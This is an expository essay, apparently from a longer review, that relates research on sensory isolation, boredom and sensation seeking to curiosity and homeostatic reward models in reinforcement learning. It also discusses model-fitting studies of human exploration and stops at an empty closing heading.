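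Some of the more dramatic reports from Hebb's laboratory have not held up. His students said that after they left isolation, walls bulged and people seemed to change size, but Zubek found that other laboratories had failed to confirm such distortions, even after 14 days of isolation. Many of Hebb's students also reported seeing things during isolation, but Myers and colleagues found that control soldiers put in the dark for a short time reported visions as often and as vividly as isolated soldiers did. The boredom and the demand for stimulation have been much easier to reproduce.

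In a more recent and much shorter experiment, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked people to sit alone with their thoughts for 15 minutes, with a button that would give them an electric shock they had already tried. Some people pressed it, and Wilson's group concluded that being alone with one's thoughts was aversive. *Is thinking really aversive?*, a critical commentary, points out that 57 per cent never shocked themselves and only 17 per cent did so more than twice, so almost everyone spent nearly all the time just thinking.

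*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* reported higher rates in its new studies, where between 63 and 89 per cent of participants shocked themselves. Helping people to think pleasant or unpleasant thoughts changed how much they enjoyed the session but had no significant effect on the shocks, so people don't seem to shock themselves mainly to escape bad thoughts. Boredom is a plausible alternative, but a few brief shocks in a quarter of an hour suggest only a mild dislike of inactivity. By contrast, nearly half of the isolated Navy men eventually asked to leave.

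### Whether sensation seekers suffer more

Zuckerman's original theory predicts that isolation is hardest on high sensation seekers, and one small experiment found this. In *Optimal stimulation levels of normal and disturbed subjects in sensory deprivation*, Brownfield gave the SSS to 70 psychiatric patients and 70 other people, then isolated a few volunteers with extreme scores. The high scorers reported discomfort, anxiety, boredom and mild hallucinations. The low scorers reported none of these and said they felt better. Participants' scores seemed to matter more than whether they were patients.

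The results of a 1969 experiment with 15 high scorers and 15 low scorers did not fit the theory. During three hours of sensory restriction, participants could press for stimulation. High scorers did not press significantly more overall, and low scorers pressed more for visual stimulation. Three hours may have been too short, since Hebb's students were content for at least four hours, and a study with groups of 15 could easily fail to detect a modest difference. But the short session can't easily explain why low scorers sought more visual stimulation.

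Button pressing may also be a poor measure of the need for stimulation. In the 1977 thesis *Psychophysiological correlates of sensation seeking and socialization during reduced stimulation*, Cox isolated 70 male students for 70 minutes. Students high in sensation seeking and low in socialization (attachment to social rules) became drowsy and appeared to use daydreams and distorted perceptions as stimulation. Their heart rate and other automatic bodily responses stayed stable, although the recording equipment's straps and wires bothered them. Someone who can daydream or doze has less reason to press a button, however much stimulation they usually want.

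Lack of stimulation is aversive to most people if it lasts long enough, but the SSS does not reliably predict who will mind it most. Learning to avoid monotony would therefore make an agent resemble people in general, but would not be enough to make it resemble a sensation seeker.

### When a negative reward differs from no reward

The obvious way to make monotony aversive to an agent is to give it a negative reward in dull places instead of zero. This often makes no difference to what the agent should do. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, show that adding a constant c to every reward changes discounted values by c/(1 − γ) in a task that never ends. If γ is 0.9 and the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, each policy loses

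$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$$

Suppose an agent can spend its time in an interesting place that gives a reward of 0.5 per step or a dull one that gives 0, and that these choices are worth 5 and 0 in total. Subtracting 1 from the reward at every step changes the totals to −5 and −10, so the agent should still choose the interesting place. Both rewards are now negative, but the agent will not give up more reward than before to avoid either place.

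The subtraction does change the agent's behavior if the agent can also end the task for a final payoff of 0. Before the subtraction, the agent stays in the interesting place because staying is worth 5. Afterward, staying is worth −5, so the agent leaves. It loses 1 on every step it stays, and leaving avoids those losses. If the exit led to another room where the agent also lost 1 per step, the subtraction would again make no difference.

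Naik and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Its best policy is to get there as fast as possible. If a designer adds 1 to every reward, all the rewards become zero and every policy is equally good. Burda and colleagues hid the ends of games from their curious agents partly because an agent with negative rewards will try to finish a game as quickly as it can.

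The sign of a reward on its own is therefore weak evidence about aversion. A better test is what the agent would give up to leave, and where it would go. A visit-count bonus never falls below zero, so an agent with no other reward has no reason to accept even a tiny penalty for an exit that leads to nothing. It would accept a penalty to enter a new room, but only for the bonus there. The Navy volunteers could also look forward to what was outside, so their requests to leave could reflect dislike of the room or attraction to everything else. The rise in listening is better evidence of aversion, because the reports stayed as dull as before.

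Shifting every reward by a constant can still affect how an agent learns. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) shows that subtracting a constant from the rewards has the same effect as starting the agent with higher estimates of what its actions are worth. If every estimate starts at 0 and every reward is negative, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps exploring. A positive shift encourages it to stick with what it knows. This explains why Merrick's Lego robot, which received a tiny positive reward for staying put, never moved.

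Naik and colleagues also found that adding constants between −8 and 8 to a task's rewards greatly changed how a standard learning algorithm performed, even though the best policy stayed the same. A penalty for dullness can therefore get an agent moving early in training. In principle, this effect disappears once the agent's estimates are accurate, whereas the isolated men's demand for stimulation grew.

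### A need that builds up

Suppose a visit-count agent can listen to a dull report, and each session counts as one visit. The bonus shrinks with each session, much as the control group listened less over time. It would shrink by the same amount whether the agent spent the time between sessions in a dark room or at a fair, so the formula cannot produce the rise in listening seen in the isolated men.

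Some rewards do grow with time. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) describes Dyna-Q+, an agent from 1990 whose bonus for a state increases with the time since the agent last visited it. But the bonus depends only on that time, and not on how much stimulation the agent has had elsewhere. If the agent had not visited a library all week, it would be drawn there just as strongly after a busy day at a fair as after a day in the dark. The isolated men, by contrast, wanted something to listen to and would apparently accept almost anything.

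To copy this, an agent needs an internal level that changes even when nothing happens outside. Homeostatic reinforcement learning provides one. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's condition by variables such as body temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point. Their "drive" measures how far the variables are from their set points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

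$$r_t = D(h_t) - D(h_{t+1})$$

Keramati and Gutkin's formula was meant for needs such as food and warmth, but it can also describe arousal. If h is an agent's arousal and the set point is 0.6, the drive is the squared distance between them, (0.6 − h)².

| Change in arousal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
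| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |

A rise of 0.1 is worth seven times as much at 0.2 as at 0.5, so a dull stock report could be worth hearing after three days in the dark but not on an ordinary day. Going above the set point also carries a penalty, as optimal arousal theory requires.

The agent also needs a rule for what happens when there is no stimulation. Suppose its arousal starts at the set point and falls by 0.1 each hour in an empty room. The agent loses 0.01 in the first hour, 0.03 in the second, 0.05 in the third and 0.11 in the sixth. The hourly loss grows although the room has not changed. Hebb's students followed a similar pattern, as they were content for several hours and then increasingly unhappy, but the agent's numbers only describe what it will trade to raise its arousal.

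Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal collecting as much of this reward as possible also keeps itself as close as possible to its set points, provided that it discounts future rewards. The reason is easiest to see by adding up the rewards:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\,(D_1 + \gamma D_2 + \gamma^2 D_3 + \dots)$$

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it gets the most reward by keeping all the later drives low. Without discounting, only the first and last drives would matter. For example, an agent's stimulation could rise from 0.2 straight to 0.6, or fall to 0 first and then rise to 0.6. Both routes earn 0.16 if γ is 1. If γ is 0.9, the direct route still earns 0.16, but the detour earns 0.124, because its loss comes first and the gain that follows is discounted.

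The theory also covers acting before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe experiments in which animals received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the animals learned to counteract the drop. When the signal came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. By similar reasoning, an agent that regulates arousal could learn to take a book on a long train journey before it gets bored.

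Other needs would affect its behaviour too. In the model, one strong drive reduces the reward for satisfying another, so a very hungry agent would get less reward from stimulation. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a version in which separate sub-agents each learn to meet one need and compete to choose the next action.

Once the agent's arousal has fallen to 0, its minimum, its drive stays at 0.36 and its reward is zero at every step. If the agent can leave the task and leaving is also worth 0, it has no preference between leaving and staying, despite being as understimulated as it can get. A penalty equal to its current drive at every step would solve this, because staying would then be worth −0.36/(1 − 0.9) = −3.6 and the agent would leave. In a task without an end, both kinds of reward lead to the same choices, so a designer might not notice the difference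 until adding an exit.

### What happens when needs refill

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether a growing need for novelty makes an agent explore better. In a grid world, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It had three needs, which it could relieve by seeing new views, picking up objects and opening or closing doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. The agent received one reward for reducing the sum of the squares of its needs and another for reaching the goal.

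Needs that grew back did not speed up learning. Agents whose needs grew by 1/160 per step first solved the task after a median of 311,832 steps, compared with 283,424 for agents whose needs never grew back. With slower growth of 1/640 per step, the median was 221,640. Metoyer had predicted that regrowth would help, but the prediction failed all four tests. The one-off reward for picking up the key and opening the door did help.

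When agents needed only new views, 11 of 20 solved the task if the need grew slowly, and none did if it grew faster. With an ordinary novelty bonus, which shrank each time a view recurred within a round, 17 of 20 succeeded. A need that grows back resembles human boredom more closely than a novelty bonus does, but it was less effective for finding the goal in this experiment.

Fast-growing needs sometimes led to something like fidgeting. At a growth rate of 1/30 per step, 18 of 20 agents ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, but none did so at the two slowest rates. The habit kept one need low while the other two rose close to their maximum. It earned far less reward than finishing the task would have, so Metoyer treats it as a failure of learning rather than the best response to the reward. In a second task, agents repeated pick-ups early in training but almost always stopped.

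Metoyer also gave some agents an action that reset their needs without requiring them to do anything else. Only 2 of 80 agents with this action solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Total relief was limited, and the best policy was to use the reset once or twice and still reach the goal, but most agents failed to learn this. A modest penalty for each reset restored their performance. Cox's daydreaming students could also get relief without leaving the room, which is one reason a need for stimulation doesn't always make someone go and look for it.

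### The dark room problem

Some theories seem to predict that people should like isolation. Karl Friston's free energy principle, an influential theory in neuroscience, proposes that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low. Critics object that they could best do this by sitting in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version of this objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks the limited appeal of such a life shows that perception and action serve purposes beyond reducing surprise.

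The usual reply is that surprise depends on what an organism expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable a series of experiences is in itself from how improbable it is under the organism's model of the world. Evolution and experience have led people to expect to eat, drink and move about, so being locked in a dark room is very surprising to them, even though each minute there is like the last.

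Suppose an agent's model assigns darkness a probability of 1 per cent and divides the rest equally among 20 everyday scenes, or 4.95 per cent each. The surprise of darkness is −ln(0.01), or 4.6, while that of each everyday scene is 3.0, so an agent that wants to minimise surprise should leave the dark room. But if the agent learns from experience and comes to assign darkness a probability of 99 per cent, the surprise of darkness falls to 0.01 and that of each everyday scene rises to 7.6, so it should stay.

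The reply therefore works only if some expectations resist learning. The surprise-minimising agents that stood still in a quiet maze had no such expectations, since they estimated probabilities from events in the current episode. People do seem to have them, at least over a week. The isolated Navy men were still listening to more stock reports on day 7, which is hard to explain if they were coming to expect an empty room.

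An expectation that the agent can't unlearn works much like a set point. Keramati and Gutkin note that their drive can be read as the surprise of finding an organism in a particular condition. An agent that permanently expects an arousal of about 0.6 will act to keep its arousal there. This answers the objection, but it makes the theory less informative about boredom, because the preference for stimulation comes from an expectation the theorist put in. If someone enjoys dark rooms, the theorist can say that the person expected to be in one. Testing the explanation would require an independent measure of people's expectations.

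Another reply is that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about finding information or something useful outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that the same kind of optimism would explain why an agent entered the dark room, if it expected to be somewhere dark. The objection seems right, because an explanation that works equally well for entering and leaving does not predict which will happen.

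### Boredom and the desire to know something in particular

In *Boredom and curiosity*, Seiler and Dan (2024) compare boredom to hunger for information and curiosity to appetite for it. They warn that it can be hard to tell which one caused an action, because both lead people to look for information. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* found that people avoided options that gave them little information. It describes boredom as an unpleasant push away from such situations, in no particular direction, and curiosity as a pleasant pull towards something specific.

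Computer scientists have tried to build a drive like boredom into agents. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* combines a motive that restores balance with one that keeps driving the agent away from it. A bored agent in this model must find information worth adding to what it knows. Such agents consistently learned to predict the effects of their actions better than other curious agents. This shows that a form of boredom can help an agent learn, but a bored person in an empty room grows more willing to accept information that is hardly worth having.

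Berlyne had made a similar distinction in 1960. In diversive exploration, a person looks for stimulation or relief from boredom. In specific exploration, they want to find out a particular thing. Berlyne thought that diversive exploration had quite different causes from curiosity, although later writers called both kinds of exploration curiosity. The Navy men were probably exploring diversively, since they are unlikely to have suddenly become interested in share prices. Boredom susceptibility, as the SSS measures it, also relates mainly to diversive exploration.

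Ady and colleagues argue that standard intrinsic rewards miss specific curiosity. A reader who comes across an unexplained stain on a wall in a detective novel wants to know how it got there, so they turn the page. A surprise bonus rewards an agent for seeing the stain, which encourages it to look at the stain again, even though the answer is somewhere else and only needs to be found once. Ady and colleagues also point out that an agent can receive a novelty bonus only after it has seen something, when the thing is already less new.

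The argument is slightly too strong, because curious agents' bonuses shrink with repetition and can draw them through familiar places towards new ones. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that, with some newer methods, the agent plans a route to places where it expects to find something new. But an agent with a general novelty bonus still has no reason to prefer the page that explains the stain over an equally unfamiliar page from another book.

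*Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning* (Ady, Günther and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple agent that does have such a reason. The agent moved around an 11-by-11 grid with no rewards. Whenever it reached the centre, the program chose a target square near the top and gave the agent a temporary set of values, zero at the target and negative elsewhere, that led it straight there. The program erased these values when the agent arrived. A separate, lasting set of values recorded which places had triggered a search.

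Over 30 runs of 5,000 steps, the centre gained the most lasting value, while the targets gained little. The agent therefore learned to return to the place where questions arose rather than to the places where they were answered. The researchers chose in advance what would start and end a search, so the agent couldn't recognise for itself that it didn't know something. The centre's value also didn't depend on how long the agent had gone without a question, so a long stay in an empty part of the grid would not have made it more inclined to return.

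## Human sensation seekers modelled as learning agents

If sensation seeking corresponds to a parameter in a learning agent, researchers should be able to estimate that parameter in people. They can fit a model agent to each person's choices over a long series of trials, then check which parameter rises with scores on a sensation-seeking questionnaire. The candidates so far are a bonus for novelty, a liking for stimulation, a tolerance of uncertainty, and randomness in choice. Different candidates have correlated with the scores in different experiments, and most of the correlations are small.

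### A novelty bonus worth 4 pence

In *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008) looked for a novelty bonus in 15 adults playing a gambling game in a brain scanner. On each trial, a player saw four landscape postcards and picked one, which paid either £1 or nothing. Each card had its own fixed chance of paying, about one in three on average, which players could learn only by choosing the card repeatedly. On a fifth of trials, a new card replaced one of the four. Before the game, players had looked at half the cards several times without learning what they would pay. A card they had never seen was therefore no better than a familiar-looking one, and its payout was no more uncertain.

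The model agent keeps an estimate, Q, of what each card is worth. After each choice, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the result:

$$Q_{new} = Q_{old} + \nu\,(r - Q_{old})$$

Here r is the payout in pounds and ν is the learning rate. Novelty affects only the starting estimate. The agent matched people's choices best when unseen cards started at 41 pence and familiar ones at 37, so novelty was worth about 4 pence. This advantage fades with learning. If ν is 0.2 and two cards pay the same, the gap shrinks by a fifth each time both cards have been chosen once more, and it is less than half a penny after ten choices of each.

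The bonus varied between players, from −17 to 53 per cent of the familiar cards' starting value, and those with a negative bonus tended to avoid new cards. Activity in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region that responds to reward, followed the novelty bonus as well as the payouts. This novelty signal was stronger in people who scored higher for novelty seeking on Cloninger's Tridimensional Personality Questionnaire, which measures a trait closely related to Zuckerman's. The signal was not linked to scores for harm avoidance or reward dependence.

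That makes the novelty bonus a reasonable candidate, but 15 people are very few for a correlation with personality. The correlation was also between questionnaire scores and brain activity, rather than choices, and it appeared just outside the area where the group as a whole showed the novelty signal. Postcards are also not very exciting, so someone could prefer an unfamiliar landscape without having any taste for intense experiences, which are a large part of sensation seeking.

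### Giving up points for electric stimulation

Norbury and colleagues tested the taste for intensity more directly. Their 45 participants first learned how many points eight abstract patterns were worth, from 25 to 100. Half of the patterns then came with a 75 per cent chance of a mild electric stimulus to the hand. Before the task, the researchers adjusted the current for each person until it felt "stimulating but not painful". Every choice was between a pattern that could deliver the stimulus and one that could not, and the points counted towards a cash bonus.

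The model adds a fixed number of points, θ, to any pattern that might deliver the stimulus. Someone with a θ of 25 would value a 50-point pattern that might deliver it as much as a 75-point pattern that never would. θ was negative for 28 of the 45 people. On average, participants chose the stimulating pattern 69 per cent of the time when it was worth more points, 45 per cent when the points were equal and 20 per cent when it was worth less. Individual rates at equal points ranged from 7.5 to 92.5 per cent, however. Eight people clearly sought the stimulus and 13 clearly avoided it.

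People with higher scores on the Sensation Seeking Scale (SSS) had a higher θ (a correlation of 0.33), but their choices were no more random. In a second experiment with 28 men, θ correlated at 0.39 with a shorter sensation-seeking scale when the men took a placebo. None of the other scales in the same impulsivity questionnaire predicted θ. So in this task, liking the stimulus was associated with sensation seeking but not with acting hastily.

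The men also did the task after taking haloperidol, which blocks a type of dopamine receptor, and the correlation with sensation seeking disappeared. The drug had no effect on θ across the whole group. It lowered θ only in the eight men who, on placebo, had chosen stimulating patterns faster than other patterns. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results, so the finding is tentative, though worth following up.

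A novelty bonus would not easily explain these choices, because novelty wears off and the average preference for stimulating patterns did not change across the four quarters of the task. However, opposite changes in people who liked the stimulus and people who disliked it could have cancelled out in the average. The average also shows no sign of a set point, since people who were regulating their arousal should have been less keen on another stimulus after a run of them. Each person received only one strength of stimulus, so the experiment could not show whether anyone preferred a middle strength.

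### Separating stimulation from uncertainty

The stimulus in that task came only some of the time, so anyone who chose a stimulating pattern was also choosing not to know what would happen. Wong, Hauser and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulation uncertainty reveals distinct mechanisms of sensation seeking and impulsivity*, tried to tell the two apart. Their model gives each option a value of

$$Q = R + \theta S_\mu + \omega S_\sigma$$

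R is the expected reward, S_μ is the expected probability of stimulation, and S_σ is the uncertainty about that probability. The weights θ and ω describe how much a person likes stimulation and uncertainty, and either can be negative.

The model agent learns about stimulation by counting. For each option it keeps one count, a, of the times stimulation came and another, b, of the times it did not, both starting at 1. Then

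$$S_\mu = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad S_\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{ab}{(a+b)^2\,(a+b+1)}}$$

An option that the agent has never chosen has an expected probability of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.29. If stimulation comes on 5 of 10 choices, the expected probability stays at 0.5 but the uncertainty falls to 0.14. After 50 of 100, it falls to 0.05. Experience therefore removes most of this uncertainty, even if the stimulation remains as unpredictable as a coin toss, so ω weights what the person has yet to learn more than randomness.

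The agent does not always pick the option with the higher value. Its probability of choosing option B over option A is

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q_B-Q_A)/\tau}}$$

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the choices are. The full model also allows for a tendency to press the same button as last time.

A single choice is hard to interpret. For example, suppose A has a reward of 0.6 and has delivered stimulation on 5 of 10 choices, while B has a reward of 0.5 and has delivered it on 9 of 10.

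| Person | θ | ω | τ | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about reward | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 27% |
| Likes stimulation | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 73% |
| Dislikes uncertainty | 0 | −6 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Chooses almost at random | 0 | 0 | 1 | 48% |

The person who dislikes uncertainty picks B, the more stimulating option, about as often as the person who likes stimulation, because B is also more predictable. Even the person who chooses almost at random picks B more often than someone who cares only about reward.

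Wong and colleagues first applied the model to the electric stimulation data, pooling 73 people from the two experiments. Patterns in that task had either no chance or a 75 per cent chance of stimulation, so the stimulating patterns were also the uncertain ones. The researchers therefore could not estimate both weights at once and fitted a stimulation model and an uncertainty model separately. The uncertainty model predicted choices considerably better.

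Among the 67 people with questionnaire scores, sensation seeking correlated at 0.30 with θ in the stimulation model and at 0.27 with ω in the uncertainty model. The average ω was negative, so most people avoided uncertainty and high scorers avoided it less. The same choices could therefore mean that sensation seekers enjoy stimulation or that they are less bothered by uncertainty about whether it will come. The reanalysis was exploratory and, with this design, could not distinguish between these explanations.

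### The experiment with 527 people

Wong and colleagues then designed a new experiment and registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. They recruited 619 people online and analysed the results of 527. Each participant played four rounds with six pictures of objects. In the first 30 choices of each round, they learned how much the objects paid, seeing the result for both the object they chose and the one they rejected. In the next 30, choosing an object could also set off a spinning, coloured animation that lasted 1.4 seconds.

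Each object had a 15, 50 or 85 per cent chance of starting the animation. Someone who likes stimulation should favour the 85 per cent objects over the 15 per cent ones, although the two are about equally predictable. Someone who likes uncertainty should favour the 50 per cent objects. The researchers reminded participants that the animation had no effect on rewards, so learning to predict it could not help them earn more.

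The table compares the results for sensation seeking with those for impulsivity, which the researchers measured with the Barratt Impulsiveness Scale.

| Measure | Sensation seeking | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|
| How widely people spread their choices over the objects | r = 0.12 | r = 0.05, not significant |
| Reward earned | r = −0.12 | r = −0.05, not significant |
| Randomness of choice (log of τ), adjusted for the other trait, age, IQ and gender | r = 0.14 | Not significant |
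| Change in the effect of uncertainty on each choice | 0.090, less avoidance | −0.099, more avoidance |

All of these effects are small. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for about 1.4 per cent of the variation between people. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 54 of every 100 people with above-average sensation-seeking scores would spread their choices more widely than average, compared with 50 if there were no link.

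The researchers had predicted that high scorers would have a higher ω, as in the reanalysis, but the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08) and not significant. In a second analysis, which used individual choices instead of one fitted number per person, uncertainty put off high scorers a little less than other people, as predicted. The average effect of uncertainty in the regression was −1.70, and a score one standard deviation higher weakened it by only 0.09, or about 5 per cent. This result was only just significant (p = 0.033), and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. Because the two analyses gave different answers, the evidence that sensation seekers tolerate uncertainty is weak.

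The model may also overestimate how much people avoid uncertainty. Uncertainty about an object falls each time a person chooses it, so someone who keeps picking a favourite for a reason the model leaves out will appear to be choosing it because it is certain. The researchers tried a version with a habit of returning to the last object, but a habit of pressing the same button fitted better, and neither would capture a lasting preference for one object.

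Wong and colleagues give more emphasis to an exploratory finding about θ and ω together. Higher sensation seeking went with more tolerance of uncertainty among people who gave the animation an unusually low weight, but with less tolerance among people who gave it a somewhat above-average weight. This makes some sense, because a person who wants the animation should prefer an object that reliably produces it. The interaction was reversed for impulsivity, and the difference between the two traits was highly significant (p < 0.001). However, the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the results for individual choices, and an interaction between two fitted parameters needs to be replicated in a second sample.

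### What the extra randomness might be

Of the candidates, randomness (τ) had the clearest link with sensation seeking, but it is the hardest to interpret because it includes everything the model's other terms fail to explain. Wong and colleagues mention lapses of attention, imperfect learning and missing variables as possible contributors. High scorers failed to respond on more trials, but this did not fully account for their lower earnings. They responded no faster than anyone else, so they weren't simply rushing.

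High scorers did not fall further behind from one round to the next, which they should have done if boredom with the repetitive task were building up. This counts against boredom as an explanation, even though boredom susceptibility is one of the four SSS subscales. A taste for the animation can't explain the whole difference either, because high scorers were already earning less early in the rounds, before there was any animation to seek. The gap appeared to widen once the animations began, but not significantly.

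Raising an agent's temperature, τ, makes all its choices less consistent, so it picks a dull option over an exciting one more often than before. Norbury and colleagues found no link between randomness and sensation seeking, although a study of that size could easily have missed a correlation of 0.14. They did find that high scorers gave stimulation a higher value. An electric stimulus to the hand may be a better test of that than an animation on a home computer. The animation hardly affected what people chose, and its average effect in the regression was 0.056 and not quite significant.

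Wong and colleagues also asked participants to rate the animation, which averaged 78 out of 100 for pleasantness and 65 for arousal. High sensation seekers found it slightly more arousing than others did, but not more pleasant. Neither rating predicted the weight people gave to stimulation. If people seek stimulation for the arousal it brings, we might expect those who found the animation more arousing to give stimulation more weight.

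Optimal arousal theory predicts that the same arousing animation will attract someone below their preferred level of arousal and repel someone above it, and these effects could cancel out in an analysis that tests for a linear relationship. To check this, researchers would need to know how aroused each person was before choosing, but the ratings measured only the animation. The finding, which was also exploratory, counts against the idea that more arousal is always better, but it doesn't rule out a preferred level.

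### Impulsivity and the two kinds of randomness

Among the 527 people, sensation seeking and impulsivity correlated at only 0.17, and the two traits had opposite effects on how people responded to uncertainty. The difference between these effects was significant (p = 0.004) and is better supported than either effect alone. It would be hard to explain if both questionnaires measured a general readiness to take risks.

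Dubois and Hauser (2022), in *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity*, found a rather different profile. Their 580 participants tried to pick large apples from trees. They had already seen three apples from some trees, one from others and none from the rest, and one type of tree was known to give small apples. Participants had either one pick or six. Trying an unknown tree first made sense with six picks, and participants did so 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when they had only one pick.

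The model included a bonus for untried trees and a separate parameter, ε, for the share of choices made regardless of what the person knew. People who scored higher on impulsivity had a higher ε. Wong and colleagues, by contrast, found that randomness was associated with sensation seeking but not with impulsivity.

The two results may concern different kinds of randomness. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.9 and 0. An agent with a temperature of 0.1 chooses them 73, 27 and almost 0 per cent of the time, so nearly all its mistakes are choices of the option worth 0.9. An agent that usually takes the best option but picks at random 10 per cent of the time (ε = 0.1) chooses them about 93, 3 and 3 per cent of the time. It makes fewer mistakes, but half of them are choices of the option worth 0. Wong and colleagues' model had a temperature but no ε, so it couldn't separate the two kinds of randomness.

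They suggest another explanation, that impulsive people choose more erratically when unsure about rewards but become cautious when unsure about a sensation. Nobody has tested this. The experimental results consistently indicate that sensation seeking and impulsivity are different traits, but they differ on how an impulsive agent would behave. None of the tasks required people to hold back an action, so they don't measure failures of restraint.

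### Whether a choice task can measure a trait

A parameter that corresponds to a trait should stay roughly the same from month to month and from task to task. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) tested this for several common measures of exploration. Participants completed three gambling tasks, and 175 of them repeated the tasks six weeks later. On a scale where 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative positions, the fitted parameters scored between about 0.1 and 0.5, while most of the questionnaires scored above 0.75.

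The parameters also correlated weakly between tasks. The weight on uncertainty in one task correlated at 0.12 to 0.39 with the weight in another, and some correlations for the use of expected reward were negative. When the researchers simplified the models and combined the tasks, they extracted two more general measures of exploration. Neither predicted how exploratory people said they were, and both were strongly related to working memory. Participants filled in scales for curiosity and openness, not the SSS, but the results suggest that a single game may not reliably measure a personality trait.

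Unreliable measurement also shrinks correlations. If a parameter has a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire has one of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.2 will show up as about 0.12. The real link between sensation seeking and randomness could therefore be somewhat stronger than Wong and colleagues observed, but it would still explain only a small part of the differences between people's choices. They adjusted for IQ, which makes it less likely that the link just reflects general ability. The reward and sampling correlations in the table are not adjusted for IQ.

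### Which curiosity reward fits people best

Other experiments test which curiosity reward best describes people on average, regardless of personality. In *Novelty is not surprise*, Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021) had 12 people search for a goal image among ten other images. Each image had four buttons under it. For most images, one button led a step closer to the goal, one did nothing, and two led to traps from which the player had to start again. Pressing buttons at random would take about 10,000 moves to reach the goal. People took 118 on average the first time, although they had no indication along the way of whether they were getting closer.

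Seeking novelty leads an agent towards the goal because traps soon become familiar and the images it has seen least are near the goal. A model with a novelty reward predicted 51 per cent of people's moves during the first search. The best model that sought surprise predicted 46 per cent, and one that started with optimistic estimates of every button's value predicted 36 per cent. Random guessing would predict 25 per cent.

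Surprise did affect how fast people learned, but it did not act as a reward. After five rounds, the researchers secretly swapped two of the images. People adapted quickly, and the model could match them only if surprising events made it learn faster. Its learning rate was 0.06 after an expected event and more than eight times as high after a very surprising one.

Novelty led towards the goal in this maze, so following it was also a sensible strategy. Xu and colleagues did not test information gain, and they noted that people asked to draw an accurate map might explore differently. They predicted that people who expected to find a better goal elsewhere would keep exploring and might spend a long time in a novelty-rich part of the maze.

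Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built such a maze in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*. A path of six images led to a goal. The maze also had two traps and, branching off the fourth image, a random part with 50 more images. There, two of the three buttons took the player to another of the 50 images at random, and the third always led back to the path. This is a human version of the noisy TV problem in which the player's button presses change the image.

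The researchers told participants that the maze contained three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and that they had to reach a goal five times. But two of the goals were so unlikely to appear that each participant found the same goal all five times. That goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 people analysed, 3 francs for 19, and 4 francs for 17. People with the 2-franc goal had good reason to look for a more valuable one, while those with the 4-franc goal had none.

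The curiosity rewards lead to different predictions about the random part, much as they did in Gruaz and colleagues' simulated worlds. Suppose a player has made 200 moves, half of them in the random part. Each of the 50 images there has come up about twice, so its novelty, based on its share of all visits, is 4.6. An image on the path that has come up 20 times has a novelty of 2.3. Each jump also has a surprise of 3.9, however well the player knows the maze. An agent seeking novelty or surprise should therefore keep going back, while one seeking information gain should eventually stop.

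People kept returning to the random part of the maze. Those with the 2-franc goal searched for just as long in the later rounds as in the second. People with more valuable goals spent less time there, but some who had found the 4-franc goal still explored it. Getting lost does not fully explain this, because many participants knew the route. When the researchers asked them to draw the maze afterwards, 30 of the 57 correctly reproduced the whole path from the traps to the image before the goal, and at least three quarters got each step right.

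Novelty seeking fitted people's choices best, including in each of the three groups, and information gain came second. The novelty-seeking model predicted just over 40 per cent of moves in the first round and over 60 per cent in the fifth, compared with a third for guessing. It also came closest to reproducing 43 summary statistics of people's behaviour, though agents seeking surprise or information gain could imitate several of the main patterns. The model is flexible, with 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues regard it as a summary of the data and don't claim that people's minds work this way.

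People with the 2-franc goal may have done much of their exploring as a reasonable search for more money. They knew that better goals existed, and 50 little-known images were an obvious place to look. The researchers accept that continuing to search was rational and argue only that people explored the random part too much. The 4-franc group's exploration is better evidence of a taste for novelty, but the group had only 17 people, and they explored less.

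### What the maze leaves out

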